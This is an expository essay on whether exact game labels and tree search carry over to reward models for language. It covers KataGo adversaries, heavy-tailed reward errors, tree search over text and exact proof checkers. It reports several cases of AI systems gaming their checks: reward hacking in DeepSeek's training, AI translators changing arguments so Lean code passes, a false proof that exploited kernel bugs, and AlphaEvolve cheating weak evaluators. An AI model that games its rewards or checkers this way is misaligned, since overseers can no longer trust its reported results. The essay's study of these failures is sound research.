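In Go, labels require only computing time, and persuasion can't make them wrong because the rules determine who won. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean, Gleave and colleagues (2025) tested whether such labels are enough to fix KataGo's vulnerability to adversaries. They tried three defences and trained new adversaries against each one.

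In December 2022, KataGo's developer began the first defence by starting some self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack on KataGo's ring-shaped groups. These made up 0.08% of self-play games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The retrained networks defended well against the original adversary, but new adversaries beat them.

One of these found an unrelated weakness, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops it from recapturing. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and from a newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training, but another cyclic adversary later beat the May 2024 network.

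The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the team trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo faced the adversary in 18% of its training games and played itself in the rest. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary at 256 visits per move.

For the third defence, the team used a different type of neural network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. The team therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

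New adversaries beat all three:

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
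| KataGo after nine rounds | Same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The separate adversary had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo, and its training took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. It won 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The original adversary won 97% at that setting against the network it was trained to beat, so the defence was an improvement. But the adversary from the ninth round, trained with 26% of the defended program's computing power, won far more often at a higher number of visits.

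Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with different ring sizes and different stones inside. People find them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo's network learned to handle the rings it had trained on without learning a general rule for rings. This resembles Gleave's pessimistic case, in which each correction covers only a few of the possible exploits, even though the labels here were exact.

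The experiment is less of a problem for Greenblatt's weaker claim, which requires only that the reward model be right about the current policy's outputs. In every round, KataGo learned to beat the adversary it faced. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. In preference training, the policy's ordinary training finds the exploits, so a developer wouldn't have to run a separate search. But the developer would have to keep collecting labels for as long as optimisation continued.

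The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether later versions are robust. Earlier results don't clearly show steady progress. A retrained adversary won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and a later one won 65% against the December 2023 network. But the adversaries had different amounts of training, so these figures don't show that KataGo became weaker either.

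### Positions that self-play rarely visits

Ordinary self-play didn't correct KataGo's misjudgment of rings because it labels each position with the result of the game as played, which may not be the result of perfect play. If both copies of the program evaluate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, and its owner often wins. The label correctly records who won that game, but training on it reinforces the network's mistake about the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible for the weakness, since a program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may explore too little.

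*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* reports similar gaps in games whose correct results are known. The researchers trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe, about 90 for each of the game's roughly 5,500 legal positions. The program played perfectly, but in about 4% of positions its value network confidently predicted a loss for a player who could force a win, or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that came up rarely or never in training.

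When the researchers started the training games from random legal positions, these large errors almost disappeared. The network could therefore learn the correct values, but it had lacked the right examples. This method isn't practical for more complex games, which have too many positions to cover.

For Connect Four, the researchers trained AlphaZero on 7.5 million games and then had it play 100,000 games against itself in which it always chose the move its search ranked lowest. These games uncovered 52,768 different endgame positions that the value network badly misjudged. These errors do little harm in normal play, but an adversary could seek them out.

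The researchers also got more useful labels from the same games. From each position's rotations, mirror images and the version with the players' pieces swapped, they added to the training data the one whose value differed most from the network's value for the original. Combined with a change to how the program chose its moves in training, this cut the average squared error in the misjudged Connect Four positions from 2.36 to 1.29. The method works because the rules determine how each change affects the result. Text has few such exact symmetries, since even a small change of wording can make an answer better or worse.

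### Nim and the limits of what a network can learn

Even a good supply of examples may not help if the network can't learn the pattern behind them. Zhou and Riis studied this in *Impartial Games* (2022) using Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last object wins.

Whether the player to move can win depends on how many 1s are in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary. If every count is even, that player loses against perfect play, and otherwise they can win. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the binary numbers are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001, and the columns contain one, two, one and five 1s. The only winning move is to reduce the heap of 9 to 2, or 0010, which makes the counts zero, two, two and four.

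Such odd-or-even patterns are hard for neural networks to learn, because changing a single heap can reverse the result. A player who sees all but one of the heaps in Nim may know nothing useful about who will win, whereas a player who sees most of the board in Go or chess can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its value network identified the winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps and just over 60% with six, but did about as well as guessing with seven. In the five-heap position above, the policy output gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%, and the search tried the winning move in only about nine of its 4.2 million passes. In the starting position with seven heaps, a search of the same size failed to identify any of the three winning moves.

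Two further experiments suggest that the odd-or-even pattern was the main obstacle. In the first, the researchers replaced the neural network with tables that stored a separate entry for each five-heap position. The program then chose the right move about twice as often as the policy network had, although its value estimates were no better. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player could take objects only from certain heaps. The best strategy in this version is to take one object at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training, but this game is also much simpler in other ways. The researchers used a small network and don't rule out that some version of AlphaZero could master Nim.

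Self-play makes the odd-or-even pattern harder to learn because its early labels are unreliable. Weak players often lose positions they could have won, so the program stores many positions with the wrong result. In chess and Go, the network can still learn something from these games, which improves its play and therefore the next labels. Zhou and Riis argue that even a modest share of wrong labels can stop a network from learning an odd-or-even pattern, so this improvement may never start.

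They also distinguish between a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert, which finds the best move in any legal position. Self-play mainly trains champions. A champion can avoid positions it misjudges unless its opponent can force it into them, but a reward model must score whatever answers the policy gives it.

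## Closed and open state spaces

Go's state space is closed in the sense that any position a program reaches, however strange, is still a Go position, and the rules determine who wins from there. The space of answers judged by human preference is open, because a language model can write an answer unlike anything its labellers have seen, and their instructions may not determine whether it is good.

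### What makes a state space closed

A state space is the set of all situations a system can reach. It is closed if it meets three conditions:

- Every reachable state is of the same kind.
- The same rules apply in every state.
- Every way of finishing has a defined result.

Go meets all three conditions. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the game as a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the next state after each action, and a function that gives the result as 1, 0 or −1. The same functions apply to any arrangement of stones, even one that no sensible player would create.

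A closed state space can be large and unsolved. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, and nobody knows who wins from the empty board if both sides play perfectly, although there is an answer.

Text meets the first two conditions. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the writing of an answer as a series of steps that each add one token, a word or part of a word, until the text ends or reaches a length limit. The rules for moving from one state to the next are as exact as in Go, but they don't determine the result, so something outside the text has to supply it. An answer key can do this for an arithmetic problem, which makes the space closed, but a letter of condolence has no key, so its space is open.

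A result can be missing for two reasons. Sometimes people would agree on a score if asked, but the training comparisons include nothing similar, so more labels would help. In other cases, the labellers' standards don't determine a score. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job and the model replies with an ambiguous short story. Some labellers may find this wise and others evasive, and their guidelines may not mention stories. Collecting more labels would show how much the labellers disagree, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

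Action in the real world may meet none of the three conditions. An AI agent told to raise a company's sales might change prices, write to customers or hire a contractor, and no simulator covers everything that could follow. If a customer misunderstood the contract, whether the sale counts as a success may depend on a standard nobody has written down.

### Bounded results and unbounded scores

Game results also range only from −1 to 1, so a value network with the same range can overrate a position by at most 2. In Monte Carlo tree search, one such error among 100 visits changes a move's mean value by at most 0.02.

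A reward model's score usually has no limit. Bradley-Terry training favours wide gaps between scores, since the loss on a correctly ordered pair keeps falling as the gap grows. If one in 100 of a policy's answers were scored 1,000 points too high, its average score would rise by 10, which could easily exceed the difference between good and bad answers.

Kwa and colleagues show how such errors can defeat the KL penalty. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Whether the errors do so depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. This probability falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

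If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. To construct one, pick a large threshold t and raise the probability of outputs with errors above t to c/t, leaving the policy otherwise almost unchanged. Each of these outputs adds more than t to the total, so together they raise the average by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly

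(c/t) · log( (c/t) / Pr(X > t) )

The table shows this calculation for c = 10 and three invented error distributions: a power law with Pr(X > t) = 1/t³, an exponential with Pr(X > t) = e^(−t), and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In every row, the average proxy reward rises by at least about 10.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
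|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5 million |

With the power law, the policy can make its exploits rarer and more extreme until they add almost nothing to the KL penalty. If true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy can't be much better than it. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value stays the same, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

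If the reward model's errors are light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average error. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's true value without limit.

As in Gui and colleagues' theory of best-of-n, heavy-tailed errors can eventually make selection useless if a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed terms is very large, usually only one of them is extreme. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the extreme term is nearly always the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes cases in which more optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

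Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, which gives it some protection against the catastrophic case. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In the last row of the table, errors above a million have a starting probability of 10^(−18) under the power law, so best-of-1,000 could raise that probability only to 10^(−15).

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

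Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to generate it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4, as much as best-of-n with 1.7 million samples, but would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more harmful exploits may exist.

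Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, and under the theory above the KL penalty should then work well. Yet Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall as optimisation continued. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors depend on true value, but they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

One of their examples shows why it matters whether the proxy's error depends on true value. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals the true value except for mediocre answers (true value between −1 and 1), where it adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But an answer with a proxy reward above 6 is more than a million times as likely to be mediocre as excellent, so selecting for ever higher scores keeps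 returning mediocre answers.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the KL penalty as the core safeguard, and notes that many other regularisation methods have appeared and then disappeared in the next generation of models. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why preference training has worked. Their theorems show that catastrophic policies exist when errors are heavy-tailed, but training may not find them. They expect that reward and the KL penalty will more likely grow together when training maximises reward minus the penalty, which leaves room for real improvement.

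### Limiting the score or the policy

A developer can rule out the catastrophic case by giving the reward model's score an upper and lower limit, for instance by passing it through a sigmoid. These limits are a drawback if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, clipping a stock-trading agent's rewards would remove its incentive to pursue huge gains and avoid huge losses.

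Bounding the score also leaves many errors in place. A sigmoid keeps the scores in the same order, so best-of-n picks the same answers as before. KataGo's values are bounded too, and its error in judging ring-shaped groups is still large enough to lose the game.

In reinforcement learning, however, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* by raising a proxy's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. The 8th power, for example, turns scores of 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 256 and 6,561. The ranking stays the same but the tail becomes heavy. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these scores with a KL penalty, the reward from a stronger evaluator model rose and then collapsed.

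The collapse largely disappeared when KL divergence was replaced with Rényi divergence of order 2 or higher, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily. For the policy in the last row of the table, the KL divergence under the power law is 0.0003, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18.

Zhang and colleagues made the heavy tails artificially, and they note that common open reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Their experiment therefore demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show that it is common. Their theorem limits only how far the proxy reward can rise and doesn't guarantee that the true value rises with it.

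Even when scores are bounded, a developer has to decide how far to trust the highest ones. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) rescale scores to between 0 and 1 and estimate, for each prompt, how many answers score near the top. They call the tail heavy if many do, which is not how Kwa and colleagues use the term. Their method selects almost as aggressively as best-of-n when high scores are rare and more cautiously when they are common. They report that it outperforms fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

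### Meaningless stones and moved walls

If a closed state space were enough to make search reliable, AlphaZero-style programs should handle any legal position. Lan and colleagues tested this by adding one or two meaningless stones to positions from real Go games. They counted a stone as meaningless if playing it helped its owner no more than passing. They used a strong version of KataGo with 800 simulations to check that the added stones barely changed the chance of winning.

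The target was KataGo with fewer simulations. An attack on a game succeeded if KataGo judged some position correctly before the stones went down and badly wrong afterwards, with an error of at least 50 percentage points in the chance of winning. In a separate attack, the stones had to make KataGo switch from a good move to one that lowered its chance of winning by at least that much. The table gives the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which each attack succeeded with at most two stones:

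| KataGo's simulations | Badly wrong chance of winning | Losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

In one position, KataGo has a move that kills a large white group. When two irrelevant stones are added, it instead saves four of its own stones elsewhere and lets the group live, a mistake that amateur players can see. In a sample of 100 examples from all the experiments, amateurs quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of cases, but could identify only 70% of the errors that programs with search made in response.

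One-stone attacks on the network without search work partly because the network relies heavily on the most recent moves, and a pointless stone is an unusual last move. When Lan and colleagues averaged the policy output over two orderings of the same moves, the attacks' success rate fell from 84% of games to 58%.

These figures describe the worst position the attack found in each game, often after tens of thousands of evaluations, so they don't mean that KataGo fails in 58% of such positions. Fifty simulations is also a small search. The added stones kept the game within the rules of Go. This closure guaranteed that the new positions had a result, and more search brought KataGo closer to it, but the network's judgement didn't carry over to those positions.

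Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, found a similar failure in a far smaller state space. They trained AlphaZero-style agents to cross a maze of 64 squares with two walls, each with a gap at one end. In the hardest test they swapped the gaps, so the agent had to go right where it had learned to go left, and vice versa. The search had an exact simulator of the new maze, but the network's only input was the agent's coordinates, which did not show that the gaps had moved.

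Standard AlphaZero search failed in the swapped mazes, and larger searches barely helped. The network still gave high values to squares near the old gap. Walking into a wall left the agent in place without a penalty, so the search could keep repeating that useless step. The search's estimate fell only because the agent discounted later rewards by 5% per step.

Tamassia and Böhmer kept the network and changed the search. Their version always follows the highest current estimate, keeps the relevant part of its tree from one move to the next, and cuts off any path that returns to a square it has already visited. It found nearly optimal routes even with small searches. Cutting off those paths mattered most. Without this change, performance fell almost to zero, and the agent stayed stuck behind the wall even with a tree of 512 nodes.

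The maze is a simple case with no opponent and only 64 states, which makes repeated states easy to cut off. But it separates closure from the quality of the evaluator and the search. An outdated evaluator was enough to make standard search fail in a tiny closed space, and a search suited to the problem could correct the failure.

### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

If the open state space of language prevents AlphaZero's method from working on text, then tree search over text should fail even with a good evaluator and a suitable search rule.

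*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains why the Chinese company DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and then gave it up. The team prompted a language model to mark the steps of its reasoning. The search then looked for answers step by step, guided by a value model the team had already trained. The team trained both the policy and the value model on the resulting questions and answers, then repeated the cycle.

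The team gives two reasons for the failure. First, there are many more possible continuations than in chess. To keep the search manageable, the team limited how many it could try from each point, but it could then get stuck with mediocre ones. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, and the team found it hard to train one accurate enough for the cycle to keep improving. Search with the initial value model could still improve answers, but the team could not reproduce the repeated improvement that makes AlphaZero strong.

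DeepSeek also explains that partial answers are hard to evaluate because a model that reasons at length often revises what it wrote earlier, so an early mistake may not affect the final answer. In Go, a stone played in the wrong place stays on the board unless the opponent captures it.

The team had similar trouble with process reward models, which score each step of an answer instead of only the end. The team found it hard to define a step, and harder to decide whether one was correct. Labels from models weren't accurate enough, and labels from people were too expensive to collect at scale. The team also writes that using such a model in training inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the model's errors. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. Process reward models did help choose among finished answers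 and guide a search.

Most of these obstacles concern the evaluator or the size of the space. A lack of defined results probably wasn't the main problem, because DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training relied heavily on mathematics and programming, where a final answer is right or wrong. DeepSeek warns that its failures don't prove these methods can't work.

Another possible cause is the rule for choosing which branch to explore. Ayush Tambde, in *Applying Tree Search Techniques to Language Models*, credits Finbarr Timbers with suggesting that DeepSeek went wrong by using UCT instead of PUCT, the rule AlphaZero uses. Unlike PUCT, UCT does not favor branches with a high probability under the policy, so the search can spend much of its time on unlikely continuations.

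### AlphaZero-style search that works for text

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, show that PUCT alone isn't enough, since accuracy with standard AlphaZero search fell once the search became large. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and on Game24, where the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. They used a value network trained on correct and incorrect solutions, and treated each line of reasoning as one move.

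The failed searches had put too many visits into a few branches. Since the standard rule favours the most visited branch, it could pass over a better one that the search had hardly explored. Ugadiarov and colleagues replaced this rule with a method from Gumbel AlphaZero, a later variant of AlphaZero. The method first selects a varied set of candidates by adding random noise to the logarithms of the policy's probabilities. It then divides the search among them using a procedure called Sequential Halving.

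With eight candidates and 24 passes, for example, each candidate gets one pass in the first round, and the search drops the four with the lowest combined scores. The remaining four get two passes each, and the last two get four each. A candidate can't use up most of the passes early just because its first estimate was high.

The researchers call their version ReSCALE. It uses the same language model and value network as the standard search. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

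| Task | Search | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | AlphaZero | 56.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K | ReSCALE | 55.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Game24 | AlphaZero | 74.4 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Game24 | ReSCALE | 71.6 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

Best-of-32 with the same value network reached 53.4% on GSM8K and 54.1% on Game24. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing Sequential Halving lowered the score by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

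ReSCALE's gain on GSM8K from medium to large searches is only half a point, which is within the variation between settings, so the safer conclusion is that it stopped the decline. Both versions used the same evaluator, so the decline came from how the search used the evaluator's scores, as it did in the maze.

Ugadiarov and colleagues used search only to answer questions, whereas DeepSeek wanted to train on what the search found. *DeepSearch* (2025) is closer to DeepSeek's aim. It builds tree search into training on reasoning problems with checkable answers, as an alternative to training for longer.

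The evaluator and the search rule were therefore the main obstacles in these experiments, and the number of possible continuations added to the difficulty. None of the experiments tested an open space in the strict sense, because every problem on which search succeeded had a right answer. The value networks could learn from correct labels, and the researchers could tell when a larger search had made the answers worse.

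For open-ended writing, where DeepSeek-AI describes correctness as "inherently more subjective and nuanced", a value network would have to learn from people's preferences or a reward model's scores. Sequential Halving fixes a search that neglects good branches, but it doesn't define what counts as a correct result in open-ended writing.

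## Tasks outside games that have an exact checker

A language model that writes a mathematical proof has no opponent, and its possible outputs are as varied as in any other text. But a computer can check the finished proof by fixed rules. It can also compare an answer with an answer key or run a program against a test suite. These tasks have the defined result that text usually lacks, so they help show which feature of games matters most. Strong search and training should fail here too if AlphaZero needed an opponent or a small set of legal moves, but should work if it mainly needed true results.

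Search mostly works on tasks with an exact checker, and the simplest reason is that a wrong answer can't outrank a right one. Suppose a policy solves a problem in one attempt out of 100. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 15% at n = 16 and 99.4% at n = 512. An exact checker will identify any right answer in the sample, so adding attempts never makes the outcome worse. Best-of-n with a reward model lacks this guarantee because the model can score a wrong answer above a right one.

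A proof checker or a test suite works on a new problem, but an answer key exists only for problems that someone has already solved, so it can help in training but not later, when a user asks a question.

### Training on checked results

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training used programs instead of a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists one that runs code, one that compares the final answer with the answer key, and one that checks the format.

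For each question, the policy writes a group of answers and the checker gives each a reward r. The training algorithm then compares every answer with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an A of +1.73 and each wrong one an A of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the question gives the policy no training signal.

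DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained without human-written solutions, went from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. However, an exact checker can only reward right answers that the policy manages to write. Early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models had brought no real improvement on competition problems, and DeepSeek found that these models repeated themselves as their answers got longer.

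DeepSeek reports that rewards resisted exploitation when they came from fixed rules or from a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. The language model works best when the correct answer is a phrase or a sentence. Neither kind of reward is available for open-ended questions and creative writing, so the company relied on example answers for those. It warns that reinforcement learning alone can lead to reward hacking on poorly defined tasks. It also plots a training run in which the reward rose over several hundred steps while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

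Formal mathematics has a stricter check than an answer key, because every step of a proof has to be valid. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, learned by writing proofs that a program checked. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. That earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score, though *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that the programs took far longer than human contestants are allowed.

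On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. It also cites an account of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. That account doesn't mention tree search, so the proof is evidence for the value of exact checking but not for AlphaZero's search method.

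Gleave doubted human labels most for work too complex for people to judge. Computers confirmed the 250,000-page proof within a day, which no human referee could have done.

### Search with and without a learned evaluator

Training on checked results stalls on problems that the policy never gets right. *DeepSearch* uses tree search to find solutions to them during training. It first has the policy try each problem four times and keeps those with a success rate below 25%. For each of these, it grows a tree of reasoning steps until some branches end in answers, which the checker marks as right (+1) or wrong (−1).

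If every answer is wrong, the search picks the one the policy was most confident about and passes the −1 back along its steps. Later steps get a larger share, and a step that also leads to a right answer keeps a positive value. Training on that answer worked better than training on a random wrong answer or the one the policy was least confident about. This resembles the way self-play corrects AlphaZero's overestimates.

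Unlike AlphaZero, this search has no value network that could be wrong. It selects where to explore next based on the checked results so far, the policy's uncertainty and the depth of the branch. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks. Training it took less than a fifth of the computing time of simply training for longer.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a value network and tested a search that relied on it without a checker. They had DeepSeek models of several sizes write solutions to about 45,000 mathematics problems, then cut each solution off at four random points and had the smallest model finish it. They labelled the completions using an answer key, which gave 2.5 million labelled solutions. They used these to train a value network with 1.5 billion parameters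 to estimate, at any point in a solution, the probability that the smallest model would reach the right answer.

The search generates many solutions in parallel, 4,096 tokens at a time. After each block, it keeps the half with the highest values and continues each of them in two ways. It then chooses the final answer whose solutions have the highest total value. The table gives average accuracy on 120 problems from American high school competitions. Every method except the single answer had a budget of 256 solutions. The Bradley-Terry model is a reward model that the researchers trained on the same dataset.

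| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 19.4% |
| Unweighted vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the Bradley-Terry model | 40.6% |
| Search with the Bradley-Terry model | 42.3% |
| Vote weighted by the value model | 43.2% |
| Search with the value model | 45.7% |

Most of the gain comes from voting, which needs no evaluator. Search with the value model adds 6 points to the unweighted vote, and the last 2.5 of those points correspond to three problems. The search still helped, even though its evaluator was imperfect and the text it searched had no fixed set of moves.

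When the researchers replaced the weighted vote with picking the single highest-valued solution, search did no better than ordinary best-of-n. Suppose four solutions reach the answer 42 with values of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and one reaches 17 with a value of 0.9. Best-of-n picks 17, while the weighted vote adds up the values for each answer and picks 42 by 2.0 to 0.9. A single overrated solution can win under best-of-n but rarely wins a weighted vote, much as one overrated position has little effect on a mean over many visits in MCTS.

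The advantage also shrank when the same value model guided stronger policies. Search beat the unweighted vote by 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter policy and by 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter one, although those tests also used smaller budgets. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the stronger policy's reasoning differs too much from the solutions the value model learned from. They recommend training a new value model as policies improve, which is easy as long as there is an answer key to label the solutions.

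None of these systems faced an opponent, and all of them worked in the vast space of text. Like AlphaZero, they had a true result that can be obtained so easily that a developer can label millions of attempts. Of the differences between games and reward models, access to such a result therefore seems to matter most. The experiments can't separate the effect of the labels' accuracy from the effect of their number, because the same checker supplies both.

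### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

An exact checker tests a solution only against the written specification, which may differ from what people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The mistake would be harmless, since no proof of a false statement should pass the check. But a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove could let Lean accept a proof of a different statement from the one intended.

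In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily assume so. Checking that a formal statement is the intended one can also take a lot of work. Understanding what Axiom Math's system proved about the classification of finite simple groups requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked all of them.

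A correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that a written proof of the same theorem is correct either. An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean succeeds once the code passes, so it may change the argument to make the code pass. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, find a mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

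The checker can also have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even or triple it and add 1 when it's odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies proofs. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the proof, because the version Kumar used had a different bug that the proof exploited too. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a formal report of the kernel bug.

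Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a sign that second checkers add little, since he knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura replied, in effect, that the false proof needed two separate bugs. A later AI-assisted search found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

The Riemann hypothesis proof was checked for each of these problems. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that experts had vetted the formal statement, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and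 found no errors. Few tasks have a specification as short and well studied as this one, or as many people willing to test the checker.

### Scoring programs that evolutionary search exploits

When the goal is to find a good construction rather than prove a theorem, someone usually has to write a checker for the specific problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for computer programs using an evaluator that the user supplies. It keeps a population of programs, has a language model alter the better ones, then runs the new versions and scores them with the evaluator. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. For example, it placed 112 points on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier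 researchers had suspected that this was possible but had reached only 110 after months of trying.

But the system also found loopholes, and Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". One source of loopholes was a condition that the evaluator tested only approximately. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function sin(10πx) passes because it is 0 at each of those points, but it falls to −1 at 0.15.

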